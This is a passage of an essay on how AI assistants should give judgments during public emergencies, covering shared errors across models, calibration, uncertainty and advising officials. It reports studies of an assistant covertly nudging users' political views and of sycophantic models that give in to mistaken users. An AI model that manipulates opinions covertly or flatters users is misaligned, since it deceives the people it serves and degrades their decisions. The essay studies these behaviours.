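Rarity only partly explains the covert argument's small effect. Velez and colleagues estimated that it moved those who received it by 0.068 standard deviations, about a fifth of the effect of an open conversation. People whose habits gave the assistant more openings received more than twice as many arguments but were no more persuaded. A passing remark is probably a weak argument. The sentences about basic income totaled a median of 54 words per covert conversation, compared with 212 in the open one.

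Even this restrained campaign could hurt a company that ran it, because people in the covert group found the assistant slightly more biased and were less willing to recommend it or keep using it.

### Whether an emergency would be different

Nobody has repeated this experiment during a public emergency, so we can only infer what would happen in one. In the field experiment, the assistant had to wait for a chance to bring up the disputed subject. In a pandemic, users would raise it themselves by asking whether to send a child to school or whether the town was right to close its restaurants. The whole reply would then be about that subject, which is much closer to the open conversation than to a passing remark.

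The same experiment also gives a reason for caution, because the war in Iran came up in only 0.7% of conversations on the platform. Participants had about 64 conversations each over the eight weeks, which works out to a little under one conversation about the war for every two people. The share would probably be higher in a pandemic, because it directly affects work, school and health, and people already ask assistants about health regularly. Many people might still never ask an assistant about it.

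Those who do ask may also be hard to persuade. Velez and colleagues expect smaller effects on prominent, polarised issues, and they suspect that most users who bring up politics follow it closely and seldom change their minds. In March 2020 few Americans had any opinion about whether a virus could hang in the air, but by November many had firm opinions about closing restaurants. An assistant therefore probably has the most influence in the first weeks of an emergency, when the evidence is weakest.

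### What the figures mean for 10 million people

Among 10 million people, 1 percentage point is 100,000 people and 21 points is 2.1 million. Neither number is a forecast of how many people an assistant would sway if it were only trying to answer questions.

Both results come from models that were told to argue, and they argued against each person's existing view. Supporters heard the case against basic income and opponents heard the case for it, so their shifts would largely cancel out. In the covert group, the assistant argued against the policy to 903 people and for it to 519. If both sides moved by 21 points, total support would change by about 6 points.

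An ordinary assistant does not set out to persuade, so it moves each person less, as Hewitt and colleagues found. But it tends to give everyone the same answer, so its effects add up instead of cancelling out. The 21-point figure also describes opinions immediately after the conversation, and much of such an effect usually fades.

A realistic estimate would include how many people ask, how far the answer moves them and how much of the change lasts. Suppose, with invented figures, that 3 million of the 10 million ask about a closure, that the answer shifts support among them by 5 percentage points, and that 40% of the shift lasts a month. The lasting change is then 3,000,000 × 0.05 × 0.4 = 60,000 people. That could decide a close local vote, but it is far fewer than 2.1 million.

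### Why a shared mistake does not average out

The size of the shift matters less if the assistant is right. The particular danger of a shared adviser is correlated error, in which many people make the same mistake. Simple algebra shows how much such errors matter.

Suppose *n* equally accurate advisers each estimate how many infections a closure will prevent. Over many such questions each adviser's errors average out to zero, with variance *s*² (the average squared error), and *r* is the correlation between the errors of any two advisers. The variance of the sum of their errors is *n* individual variances of *s*², plus *n*(*n* − 1) shared terms of *rs*². Dividing by *n*² gives the variance of their average error:

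[*ns*² + *n*(*n* − 1)*rs*²] / *n*² = *s*²(*r* + (1 − *r*)/*n*)

For 1,000 advisers, the results are:

| Correlation *r* | Variance of the average error | Typical size of the average error | Number of independent advisers who would do as well |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.001*s*² | 0.03*s* | 1,000 |
| 0.5 | 0.5005*s*² | 0.71*s* | 2 |
| 1 | *s*² | *s* | 1 |

Adding advisers reduces the variance of their average error, but never below *rs*², where *r* is the correlation between any two advisers' errors and *s*² is the variance of each adviser's error. In *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources*, Clemen and Winkler (1985) described this effect by equating dependent sources with a smaller number of independent ones. At a correlation of 0.5, a thousand advisers are worth about two independent ones.

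Real models fall between the last two rows. *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* (2026) reports a correlation of about 0.68 between the errors of copies of the same model, so ten copies forecast about as well as 1.4 independent forecasters. Using several companies' models may not help much. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (Spiro, 2026) tested older models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google on 568 forecasting questions and found an average correlation of 0.77. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) found that when two models both got a multiple-choice question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on one set of tests, compared with 33% expected by chance. More accurate models also made more similar mistakes, so the problem may grow as models improve.

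Human advisers are not independent either. Spiro cites correlations of 0.1 to 0.3 among human forecasters, and INSEAD Knowledge mentions an average of 0.6 for managers' sales forecasts. If the correlation is 0.2, a thousand people are equivalent to about five independent advisers. At 0.77, a thousand assistants are equivalent to 1.3. Replacing human advice with a few similar models would therefore reduce the effective number of independent advisers from about five to about one, which is a serious loss of variety but a much smaller one than the headcount of a thousand suggests.

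The comparison is also rough. *The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (2026) argues that how much agreement counts as excessive depends on the baseline, because two models may both fail just because a question is hard. In forecasting, people who give a 10% chance to an event that then happens are all wrong by the same amount, even if they reasoned independently. The models' mistakes also do not always spread. Spiro found no clear sign that they had affected forecasts on Metaculus, a prediction website, although its users are unusually skilled and the sample was too small to rule out a modest effect.

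The formula assumes equal accuracy, but a good assistant may be more accurate than the advisers it replaces. Suppose its typical error is 30% smaller than a doctor's. Anyone who switches from one doctor to the assistant will usually get better advice, but if everybody switches, the public as a whole is more exposed to one large mistake. The variance of its average error rises from about 0.2*s*² (with doctors at *r* = 0.2) to 0.49*s*², assuming every copy of the assistant makes the same errors.

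For questions about rashes, the assistant is still the better choice, because each mistake harms one person and fewer mistakes mean less harm. Shared errors are worse when people's decisions combine. The number of hospital patients stays roughly manageable if some people go too early and others too late, but the hospital fills up if everyone overestimates the danger in the same week.

### Judging a reply by everyone who will read it

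An assistant that gives the same answer to many people is in effect setting a policy for them. A reply should therefore be judged by how well it works for everyone likely to send the same message, as Anthropic's constitution for Claude also suggests.

Suppose 100,000 people in a region ask an assistant, "I've had a fever for two days. Should I go to hospital?" and 2,000 of them need hospital care. "Go, to be safe" would be a cautious answer to one person, but as a policy it causes 98,000 needless visits and may delay treatment for the 2,000. "Stay at home" is right for 98% of the people asking but could kill some of the others. The assistant would do better to list the warning signs, such as trouble breathing or confusion, and tell anyone who has them to get help at once. If that sends 90% of those who need care and 5% of the rest to hospital, there are 6,700 visits, and 200 people who need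 care are missed. The developer can then try to reduce the 200 by improving the list.

The assistant has only the message to go on, whereas a doctor with one patient can examine them. People in very different situations may type identical words, so the assistant can ask a question before it answers, or say how its advice depends on facts it does not know.

The same test applies to scarce supplies. One person who bought a box of 20 respirators in February 2020 did no noticeable harm. If a million people had done the same on an assistant's advice, they would have bought 20 million respirators while nurses were running short. The mask answer suggested earlier, which mentioned the hospital shortage and a homemade covering, passes the test.

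An assistant's reply to a political question is in effect a policy for answering everyone who asks it, which is a reason for restraint. A neighbour who says the town was wrong to close its restaurants influences a few people. An assistant may give the same opinion to half the town's voters, and most of them won't know how it reached that opinion unless the reply explains it.

Having the assistant send people to other sources is a better way to reduce the correlation than randomly varying its answers between users, which would give some of them advice the developer had reason to think was worse. In the Chinese trial, 49.1% of parents in the chatbot group consulted a health professional about the vaccine, compared with 17.6% of the others. A parent who has also talked to a nurse may catch the chatbot's mistakes.

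### Mass error and mass correction

A shared adviser can also correct a false belief in many people at once. Velez and colleagues cite nine trials in which conversations with AI reduced belief in conspiracy theories by 0.45 standard deviations on average, more than the open conversation they tested themselves. A developer can update an assistant's answers for every user in a day, whereas new findings may take months to reach every doctor in a country.

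But true answers do not seem to have much of an advantage in conversation. When Hackenburg and colleagues told a model to use fabricated facts, its arguments did not become reliably less persuasive. If users cannot tell good evidence from bad, a wrong answer may move them about as far as a right one. The benefit then depends almost entirely on how often the assistant is right. A firm correction of the claim that vaccines cause autism is very unlikely to mislead anyone, because the evidence against the claim is so strong. In March 2020, an equally firm answer about airborne spread, based on the WHO's statement, would have misled nearly everyone who asked.

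Mistakes are also hard to undo, because a corrected answer reaches only the people who ask again. If 100,000 people a day receive a wrong answer and the developer fixes it after ten days, a million people have already read it. If 30% of them ask again, the other 700,000 are left with the old advice and no sign that it has changed. A newspaper would print a correction. A developer could do the equivalent by showing a notice to everyone who had asked the question, the next time they open the assistant.

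## When and how to give the assistant's own judgment

An assistant can do harm by keeping its conclusions to itself, even though doing so avoids mistakes that could reach a million people before anyone corrects them. The people who asked still have to act, and some of them will make worse decisions without an answer.

### What a clear answer is worth

Suppose that in early April 2021 a woman planning to visit her mother asks, "I'm fully vaccinated. Can I still give my mother COVID?" An assistant could reply that the situation is evolving and that everyone should weigh the risks for themselves, but she would then have to decide whether to go knowing no more than before. People also vary considerably in how they interpret vague words such as "likely", according to research reviewed in *The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers* (van der Bles, van der Linden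 and colleagues, 2020).

Some users have nobody better to ask, so the assistant's judgment only has to be more useful than the alternative, which may be a cousin's social media posts. This is a strong reason to give a judgment to someone with a fever at midnight, but a weaker one when someone is deciding what to think about restaurant closures and can read a newspaper, follow the council's debate and talk to the neighbours.

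Official advice can also lag behind the evidence, as it did on masks and airborne spread. Officials also sometimes make claims before the evidence supports them, and on the woman's question they did both within a week. An assistant therefore has good reason to check official claims, but no reason to expect them to be wrong in any particular direction.

### Objections to giving one

Assistants earned most of their reputation on questions that had already been answered. A model that passes medical exams may still do badly on a virus discovered after its training ended. The assistant's apparent judgment may also be sycophancy, in which case users only get their own opinions back. Measurements are needed to assess both objections, as well as the worry that one public mistake would make people stop trusting an assistant on everything else.

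Another objection is that nobody chose OpenAI, Google or Anthropic to advise the public on how to live through a pandemic. This is a weak argument against stating facts. A weather forecaster needs no mandate to predict rain, and a company that tells its assistant to defer or to balance competing views has also made a choice for the public. The objection is much stronger when the question is whose losses should count most, because a private company has no good claim to the influence its assistant's opinion could have on voters.

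The kind of judgment the assistant gives matters. "Vaccinated people seldom pass on the virus" is a factual judgment. "You should visit your mother" is a recommendation about a personal decision, which also depends on the mother's health and how much the visit means to her and the user. "The government should let vaccinated people take off their masks" is an endorsement of a public policy.

People can agree about the evidence and disagree about the policy. On 13 May 2021 the CDC said that fully vaccinated people could go without masks in most places. The cardiologist Eric Topol welcomed the change, writing that transmission after an mRNA vaccine was clearly rare, Managed Healthcare Executive reports. Lawrence Gostin, a health law professor at Georgetown University, criticised it because nobody could tell who was vaccinated, an objection he could have held while accepting everything Topol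 wrote about transmission.

### Accuracy on medical cases

*First, do NOHARM* (Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues, 2025) is the most thorough test of harm in medical advice. The team took 100 cases in which a primary care doctor had written to a specialist for advice, and added ten variants of each with irrelevant details changed. For every case, three physicians rated many possible actions, such as ordering a blood test or starting a drug, by how much good or harm each would do. The team counted an error as severe only if all three agreed.

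In the current version, which includes tests from spring 2026, individual systems made potentially severe errors in 2.9% to 24.6% of cases. Doing nothing would have risked severe harm in 37% of cases. Medical tools that search the clinical literature before answering did best. Among the 101 generalist physicians who worked on the cases, those with access to GPT-5.4 outperformed those without AI but scored below many AI systems working alone.

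More than 80% of the severe errors were omissions, such as failing to recommend an important test. The automatic grader often counted a step as missing if the answer only implied it, so the true share may be lower. Even so, the result weakens the idea that saying less is more cautious. Patients cannot easily tell an incomplete answer from a complete one because they do not know what is missing.

These figures support giving the assistant's own judgment on ordinary medicine more than on a new disease. The cases came from consultations in 2023 and 2024 about conditions that specialists already understood. In March 2020, three specialists might not have agreed on the right answers about COVID-19. Doctors also wrote the cases, using details from the patient's record, whereas the public asks questions like "How do I get rid of my headache?" *Large language models provide unsafe answers to patient-posed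 medical questions* (Draelos, Afreen and colleagues, 2025) tested four chatbots in late 2024 on 222 questions, including that one. Physicians rated 5% to 13% of the answers unsafe, depending on the chatbot. Developers have since replaced those models, but people still leave out important facts when they ask.

### Accuracy on new events

Suzgun, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries*, tested what chatbots know about events too new for their training data. On each of 14 days in February 2026, they wrote multiple-choice questions from that day's BBC News stories in six languages and put them to six chatbots with web search. Four of the chatbots answered more than 90% correctly. The best systems' accuracy fell by 11% to 13% when they had to answer without a list of options. Without web search, accuracy dropped by 31% to 46%. Failures to find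 the right page caused over 70% of all errors.

When a question contained a small false detail, chatbots that had scored 88% to 96% on questions without errors fell to between 19% and 70%, and the worst accepted the false detail 64% of the time. In an emergency, many questions will contain a rumour or a half-remembered headline, so these lower scores are probably the more relevant ones.

The test also made correctness easier to establish than it would be in an emergency, because an answer only had to match the BBC's report. On 29 March 2020, an assistant that accurately reported the WHO's position on airborne spread would have scored full marks and misled its users. To judge well, an assistant must find the latest statement and then decide whether to believe it.

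Forecasting comes closer to that, because nobody can look up the answer. AI systems now match the best human forecasters on standard questions about future events. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports that ten professional forecasters beat a team of the ten best bots by only 0.26 points per question in that summer's Metaculus tournament, a gap that could easily be chance. This is roughly the difference between assigning a probability of 60.2% and 60% to the actual outcome. In the second quarter of 2025, the bots had trailed by 20 points, roughly the difference between 60% and 49%. In September 2026, an AI won the Metaculus Cup for the first time, according to Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* (2026).

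A second comparison is less direct. In July 2026 several systems were statistically level with superforecasters, people with exceptional forecasting records, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*. The superforecasters had answered their questions in 2024, so the institute had to adjust for differences in question difficulty. Good Judgment, which sells superforecasters' predictions and has an interest in the result, criticises this adjustment in *What ForecastBench Doesn't Measure (Yet)* (2026). But the institute also acknowledges that the comparison grows less reliable with time.

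Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* raises a more serious problem for emergencies. When GPT-4.5, an older model, saw prediction-market prices along with the questions, its forecasts had a correlation of 0.994 with those prices. The model may have been mostly copying the market, and there may be no market to copy in the first week of an outbreak.

Most people also don't use the systems that win forecasting tournaments. The winners usually run several models and many searches for each question. Metaculus reports that the best bot using one simple prompt came 18th of 173 in its spring tournament. Alexander (2026) estimates in *The AI Forecasting Agenda* that ordinary chatbots are about six months behind the specialised systems, so this gap may soon close.

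Alexander also points out that researchers do not yet know how well AI handles conditional forecasts, which predict what will happen if something else does. Most disputed questions in an emergency require such forecasts. "How many people will be in hospital here on 15 December?" is a standard forecasting question, and current systems are probably as good at answering it as anyone. "How many fewer will be there if restaurants close?" is conditional, and nobody will ever see the answer because the town can't both close its restaurants and keep them open. An assistant's success on the first question is therefore only weak evidence that it can answer the second.

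### Whether stated confidence means anything

If an assistant gives probabilities, they should be well calibrated, meaning that its stated confidence matches how often its statements prove true. When it says it is 80% sure, it should be right about 80% of the time.

In *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models*, Michael, BenShushan and colleagues (2026) tested 11 models from 2024 and 2025 on trivia, exams and other tasks. On average, the models were 88% confident and 79% correct. They were most overconfident on hard questions and often underconfident on easy ones. In one task, the models guessed the age at which a person would die and estimated the chance that the guess was close. When "close" meant within one year, their average confidence was 34.2%, but the real chance was 9.6%.

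Newer models still have this problem to varying degrees. *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol was about 98% confident but right about 82% of the time. A user who took that confidence literally would expect two wrong answers in a hundred and get about 18. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 was close to calibrated in the simpler version of the test and mildly overconfident when the evidence was buried. The most accurate of the 15 models in *ConfidenceBench* (2026) was not the best calibrated, and newer models were not always better than older ones.

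An overconfident model can still have a useful sense of which of its answers are more likely to be right. Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026), in *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, had GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra pick 100 open conjectures in geometry that it thought it had at least an even chance of settling. Its probabilities were much too high, but the problems it settled tended to be ones it had given higher probabilities. A developer can partly correct such a model by lowering all its probabilities. The developer has to use questions of similar difficulty to work out how much to lower them, because overconfidence grows as questions get harder.

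None of this research measured confidence during a fast-moving emergency. The Metaculus results offer some indirect reassurance, because forecasters lose heavily when they are confidently wrong, so badly overconfident bots would have been very unlikely to match professionals.

### Whose opinion the user is getting

An assistant's judgment is of little use if it changes with the tone of the question. *SWAY* (Bhalla and Gligorić, 2026) measured how far six models' agreement shifted when a prompt suggested one view or its opposite. The models agreed more when the wording sounded more certain. During a polarised emergency, users would therefore get less independent advice the more certain they sounded.

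Telling the models not to be sycophantic helped moderately and sometimes backfired. Telling them to consider what they would answer if the user had assumed the opposite nearly eliminated the sycophancy, and the models still responded to real evidence. A developer could build this step into how an assistant answers contested questions.

Longer conversations give the user more chances to push. *It's Not Always Sycophancy* (2026) reviews several recent studies showing that models often give in to mistaken users and build on the error in later turns. Some of this may come from the model's own uncertainty, since people who are unsure also tend to give way. An emergency makes both pressure from users and uncertainty more likely. Frightened people may well also want a warm assistant, but training models to be warm can make them less accurate and more sycophantic, according to the title of an April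 2026 *Nature* paper listed in *Pander Score* (2026).

*Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* (2026) found that models gave users' unsupported claims too much weight, but when an apparently reliable source contradicted the user in the same prompt, they more often sided with the source. An assistant that searches before it answers may therefore resist a mistaken user better than one that relies on memory. But it will also tend to side with a respected source that is wrong, so it still needs the checks on official guidance described earlier.

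### Whether admitting uncertainty costs trust

Officials often worry that admitting doubt will make people stop listening. Van der Bles and colleagues tested this in five experiments, one of them on the BBC News website, with 5,780 people in total. In the first, 1,122 people read a short text about unemployment, tigers or global temperature. Some saw only an estimate, for example that 1,484,000 people in Britain were out of work. Others also saw a range, from 1,413,000 to 1,555,000, or read that the figure was uncertain and could be somewhat higher or lower.

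On a seven-point scale, average trust in the number was 4.52 with no mention of uncertainty, 4.31 with the range and 3.51 with the sentence. The difference between the first two was small enough to be chance. Trust in the people who produced the number fell slightly with the sentence and not at all with the range. Kerr, van der Bles and colleagues (2023), in *The effects of communicating uncertainty around statistics, on public trust*, found a similar result among 10,519 people in 12 countries between March and May 2020. Participants read that about 17% of people in their seventies who caught COVID-19 needed hospital care. Adding "range between 10% and 34%" left trust in the source unchanged, even though the top of the range was twice the estimate.

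An assistant can show readers how wrong a figure could be by giving a range. Many assistants instead use a standard disclaimer like "there is some uncertainty," which leaves readers to guess.

Whether people trust advice when they first hear it matters less than whether they still trust it after the facts change. *Negative consequences of failing to communicate uncertainties during a pandemic* (Batteux, Bilovich and colleagues, 2022) reports a November 2020 experiment that asked 328 British adults to imagine a government announcement about a new vaccine. One group read that the vaccine was 60% effective and that "we will be able to remove the restrictive measures". The other read that it was 50% to 70% effective, that the data did not allow a more precise figure, and that restrictions might end. Both groups then learned that the best new research put the figure nearer 40%.

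Both groups initially trusted the official equally and were equally willing to be vaccinated, so the confident announcement gained nothing. After the new research, trust and willingness each fell about a third of a standard deviation further in the group that had heard the confident announcement. The second official's range also missed the true figure of 40%, but that official lost less trust.

The two announcements differed in several ways, so the experiment cannot show whether the range, the explanation or the weaker promise caused the result. It also used a hypothetical scenario with an official as the speaker. People may judge an assistant more harshly than an official, or forget its statements sooner.

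Some real-world evidence supports this. In *The impact of nontransparent health communication during the COVID-19 pandemic*, almost 35% of 763 people who were hesitant about COVID-19 vaccines said that scientists' and politicians' communication had made them more sceptical of vaccines in general. About 61% of these people felt that key information had been missing. This is weaker evidence than the experiments because people do not always know why they hold their views.

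In *Uncertainty communication, trust and health promotion*, Gretton and Mastroianni (2025) advise communicators to explain what kind of uncertainty they face and, where possible, to point out its positive side, such as a growing body of evidence. An assistant can do this honestly by saying when the next results are due.

### What a judgment should contain

These findings suggest that an assistant should state its judgment as a probability or range, taken from published results where it can, because a model's own confidence estimates tend to be too high. It should also date the evidence, so that someone who rereads the answer in August can see that it describes the situation in April.

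The assistant should also give its main reason, so that users can notice if it stops applying or never applied to them. It should say what would change its mind and what people with different priorities should conclude. A question about whether a pharmacy is open needs none of this, and even a hard question seldom needs more than six or seven sentences.

### Vaccines and transmission, 2021

The woman's question about her mother shows how such an answer would have worked. The ASCO Post reports that when the US Food and Drug Administration authorised Pfizer's vaccine in December 2020, the trial had recorded 8 cases of COVID-19 in the vaccine group and 162 in the placebo group. The groups were about the same size, so the vaccine had prevented 1 − 8/162, or 95%, of cases. But the trial counted people who fell ill and tested positive, so it could have missed vaccinated people who caught the virus,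 felt fine and passed it on. The agency therefore said there was no evidence yet that the vaccine prevented transmission.

On 29 March 2021, the CDC published better evidence from a study of 3,950 health workers and other front-line staff who took a weekly test, whether or not they felt ill. Full vaccination reduced infections by 90%, with a 95% confidence interval from 68% to 97%. The same day, the CDC's director, Rochelle Walensky, told MSNBC that its data suggested "vaccinated people do not carry the virus, don't get sick", KION reports. On 1 April, *It's official* (Morris and Mukherjee, 2021) announced in *Fortune*'s health newsletter that vaccinated people don't transmit COVID-19. A note added the next day said that scientists disputed the claim.

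By then, a CDC spokesperson had said that Walensky spoke broadly and that "the evidence isn't clear whether they [vaccinated people] can spread the virus", according to the Washington Examiner's *CDC walks back director's claim that vaccinated people don't carry COVID-19* (2021). Fortune (2021) noted in the headline of a follow-up that caution has downsides too, and it did here. The director had claimed too much, but in correcting her the spokesperson told the public less than the CDC's own study supported.

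A little algebra shows why. Let *e* be the share of infections that vaccination prevents, and *c* how contagious an infected vaccinated person is compared with an infected unvaccinated one. If both meet the virus equally often, vaccination reduces a person's chance of passing it on by

1 − (1 − *e*) × *c*

With *e* at 0.9 and *c* at 1, the reduction is 90%. Nobody had measured *c* well in April 2021, but even if vaccinated people had been twice as contagious once infected, the reduction would still have been 80%. The CDC could be unsure about *c* and fairly sure that vaccinated people spread the virus much less. An assistant could have told the woman on 2 April:

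"You can, but it's much less likely than before you were vaccinated. A CDC study published on Monday tested nearly 4,000 front-line workers every week and found about 90% fewer infections among the fully vaccinated. You can't pass on a virus you don't have, so I estimate that your risk of infecting your mother has fallen by 70% to 95%. A new variant could make that too optimistic. If she's vaccinated too, I'd go. If she isn't, you could meet outdoors or wait until she is, depending on how much the visit matters to you both."

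By late July that year, the new variant, Delta, caused most American infections. On 30 July the CDC published a study of an outbreak in Provincetown, Massachusetts, where about three quarters of the 469 cases were in fully vaccinated people. Tests found about as much viral material in the vaccinated cases as in the unvaccinated ones, which suggested that *c* might be close to 1. Vaccination still worked well against illness. Snopes' *Did CDC Say That COVID-19 Vaccines Are 'Failing'?* quotes Walensky's estimate that it reduced the risk of symptomatic Delta infection sevenfold, and the risk of hospitalisation and death 20-fold.

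If the woman had come back on 31 July, the assistant should have corrected itself:

"In April I estimated that vaccination had cut your risk of infecting your mother by 70% to 95%. That is now too high. The Delta variant has taken over, and the CDC reported yesterday that vaccinated people who catch it may carry as much virus as unvaccinated people who do. My new estimate is 40% to 80%, and I'm less sure of it. If you're both vaccinated, you're still well protected against severe illness. I suggest taking a rapid test before you visit and opening the windows while you're there."

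That estimate would have held up for a few months. In late August the CDC reported that protection against infection in its study of front-line workers had fallen from 91% before Delta to 66%. With *c* at 1, the reduction in spread would also be 66%. Omicron required another correction in December. In England, Andrews and colleagues found that two doses of Pfizer's vaccine gave only about 9% protection against symptomatic Omicron infection after roughly six months.

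### Correcting an earlier answer

A good correction includes the old claim, the new one, what changed and what to do differently. A statement like "Guidance continues to evolve" leaves all of this out. Without the old claim, people may not realise that the new advice replaces something they still believe.

The assistant should also distinguish an answer that was wrong from one that became outdated. Walensky's statement was wrong on the day she made it, because a 90% reduction is not a complete one. The assistant's April answer was reasonable but became outdated when the virus changed. Blaming a new variant for an old overstatement would be dishonest, and critics would notice.

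An assistant should change its answer in response to evidence, not pressure. If the woman had written in April, "My brother is a nurse and he says you're wrong," the assistant should have asked what the brother had seen and kept its estimate unless her reply contained something new. If she had pasted in the Provincetown study in July, it should have revised the estimate at once. When an assistant changes its answer, it should name the fact that persuaded it, and if it can't, it probably should not have changed the answer.

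### When to give a judgment and when to hold back

An assistant should give its judgment without being asked when the matter is factual, it has found recent evidence, and the user seems about to act on a mistake. The case for speaking up is strongest when the advice is easy to follow and would do little harm if wrong, such as opening a window. It is also strong when silence could be dangerous. If someone asking about isolation rules mentions trouble breathing, the assistant should tell them to get help now.

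The assistant should give other judgments only when the user asks. Whether to visit a parent, for example, depends on things only the family knows, so the assistant should offer the facts first and make a recommendation only if the user wants one. It should also wait to be asked before estimating what a policy will achieve. Its record on such conditional forecasts is largely unknown, so it should give a wide range and explain why the range is wide.

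An assistant should not give a numerical estimate when it has found no relevant evidence, or only evidence from before a major change such as a new variant. It can still explain what is missing and when better data might arrive. It should also decline to endorse a public policy when informed people disagree about it mainly because of their values, even if the user presses for an opinion. It may still say that a policy fails to achieve its stated aim. For example, if a town closed its outdoor tables to reduce infections but kept its indoor bars open, an assistant could point out the factual mistake without taking a side on how much freedom people should give up for safety.

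## Advising someone who decides for others

A minister's aide, a mayor or a head teacher usually wants a recommendation, and an assistant has good reasons to give one. Declining to endorse a policy is reasonable when a resident asks what to think of the town's closure order, but it doesn't help the mayor who has to decide tonight whether to sign that order.

### What changes when the user is in charge

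Bad advice about restaurants may lead a resident to catch the virus or miss a dinner, but it may lead a mayor to put 200 people out of work or let an outbreak grow. The assistant should mention the people the mayor's decision would affect, because they aren't part of the conversation and a mayor under pressure may be thinking mostly about the people who called most recently.

The user is also accountable. Voters can remove a mayor, so a mayor has a claim to decide whose losses should count most. An assistant can respect this by tying its recommendation to an aim: "If your priority is keeping hospital beds free, I recommend closing the indoor market." This advice is less troubling when given to one mayor, who has other advisers and must defend the decision in public, than when given to half the town's voters.

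An aide may paste an AI assistant's answer into a memo, and the minister who reads it won't know where the reasoning came from. When an assistant drafts a memo, it should mark the claims the aide needs to check.

An assistant usually can't verify that a user is a mayor. This seldom matters, because a resident who pretends to be one only gets a thorough answer about markets. The user's powers matter more, and the assistant should establish them before it compares options. A head teacher, for example, may be able to send one class home but not to close the school.

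### Pielke's four roles

In *The Honest Broker* (2007), the political scientist Roger Pielke described four roles for experts who advise on policy. He summarises them in *Making sense of science in policy and politics*, comparing them to ways of helping a visitor who wants dinner.

| Role | What the visitor gets | When an assistant should take this role |
|---|---|---|
| Pure scientist | Facts about a healthy diet | An aide wants background, such as how the virus spreads indoors |
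| Science arbiter | Answers to whatever the visitor asks | The user knows the options and needs a particular fact |
| Issue advocate | Directions to one favourite restaurant | The user asks for a recommendation, or for help defending a decision |
| Honest broker of policy alternatives | Information on all the restaurants | The user still has to choose and may have missed an option |

The right role depends on whether the dispute is about facts or values. Pielke's example of a dispute about facts is 50 people in a hall deciding whether to shelter from a tornado, and of a dispute about values, the same people debating whether to allow abortion in their community. Deciding whether to close a market involves both. An assistant can act as an arbiter by answering questions about how the virus spreads between stalls, and as a broker by setting out options for how much income the traders should lose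 to slow it.

Honest brokering, unlike balance, sets out the available actions, including some that neither side has proposed, such as moving indoor stalls outdoors. This is usually more useful to someone who has to act.

Pielke also warns against the "stealth issue advocate", who hides a preference behind science. An assistant would do this if it left out an option it disliked, and a busy mayor would probably not notice.

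Jasanoff (2008) criticises the scheme as too simple in *Speaking Honestly to Power*, a review for American Scientist. She argues that the line between the two kinds of dispute moves as knowledge grows and, like Douglas, that values influence how scientists collect and classify information. She also denies that more options are always better. In 1984 a British commission proposed a 14-day limit on research on human embryos, and this narrower choice gave people with opposed values a politically acceptable boundary.

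Her last point is especially relevant in an emergency, because a mayor with an hour to decide can compare three options but not twelve, and whoever picks the three has already influenced the decision. 4S's *From Honest Brokers to Thoughtful Partisans?* describes an alternative from the political scientist Charles Lindblom, the "thoughtful partisan", who admits that all analysis serves some interests and still tries to help people solve the problem together. An assistant can follow this approach by telling the mayor how it chose the three options.

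Pielke thinks individuals struggle to act as arbiters or brokers in political disputes, and that committees do better. Ten copies of one model would not make a good committee, because they tend to make the same mistakes. The assistant should also refer the mayor to people who know the town.

### How advice reached British ministers

*Modules 2, 2A, 2B, 2C* (Hallett, 2025), a report by the chair of the UK Covid-19 Inquiry, examines how ministers used advice during the pandemic. Their main source of scientific advice, the Scientific Advisory Group for Emergencies (SAGE), often did not know what the government was trying to achieve. The government imposed a lockdown in March 2020, but the modeller John Edmunds told the inquiry that his group had been slow to study lockdowns in detail early that month because it was unclear whether such measures were politically acceptable.

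Ministers also confused forecasts with scenarios, which describe what would happen under certain assumptions. In autumn 2020 the government used worst-case scenarios to help justify a second lockdown, and critics attacked the modellers when events turned out differently. When an assistant gives an aide a number from a scenario, it should state the scenario's assumptions in the same sentence, because the aide may copy only that sentence.

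No economic equivalent of SAGE existed. Before a September 2020 meeting about a short "circuit breaker" lockdown, a briefing paper for the chancellor called the idea "catastrophic" and advised him to "push back strongly". It contained no analysis of the economic cost of not locking down. The Treasury's chief economist said there were too many unknowns to make reliable predictions, but that was equally true of the harm the paper did describe.

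Boris Johnson, the prime minister, therefore often faced what Hallett calls a zero-sum choice between health, which the health department defended, and the economy, which the Treasury defended. An early lockdown might have served both by being shorter. Ministers relied on a dashboard of figures and at times overlooked social harms it did not show, such as domestic abuse and the effects of missed schooling.

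The Scottish government had a better framework from April 2020. It listed four harms: direct harm from the virus, and harm to other health and care services, to society and to the economy. Hallett found this helpful but thought ministers gave the first harm so much priority that they did not look hard enough for measures with a better overall balance. An assistant could use the same list to check that it has not left out a category of harm.

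SAGE's minutes recorded a consensus, left out minority views and only occasionally included the group's level of confidence. Mark Woolhouse, an epidemiologist who advised the government, argued that this gave ministers too few options. Jonathan Van-Tam, then a deputy chief medical officer, replied that a prime minister who heard several opinions would ask which expert to believe and end up relying on one person. Hallett largely agreed with Van-Tam, but she recommended that future minutes state the group's level of confidence, explain the main uncertainties and offer a range of options.

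On 20 September 2020, Johnson sought dissenting views from Sweden's state epidemiologist, Anders Tegnell, and from scientists who disagreed with the official advice. But Hallett found that within Johnson's own office, louder voices prevailed and colleagues, particularly women, often went unheard. An assistant can avoid both problems by giving its main conclusion first, then the best minority view and what the user should do differently if that view is right.

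Robert Harrison, an official who came from national security, told the UK Covid-19 Inquiry (2025) he was struck that no domestic body brought all the evidence together for decision-makers. Few mayors have such a body either. An assistant could put the health, economic and social evidence on one page within minutes, which may be the most useful thing it can do for a mayor.

### Questioning how the decision is made

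*Desired behaviour for AI advising humans on important decisions*, an April 2026 research note from Forethought, proposes rules for such conversations. Its author spent a couple of days on the problem and calls the conclusions "very tentative".

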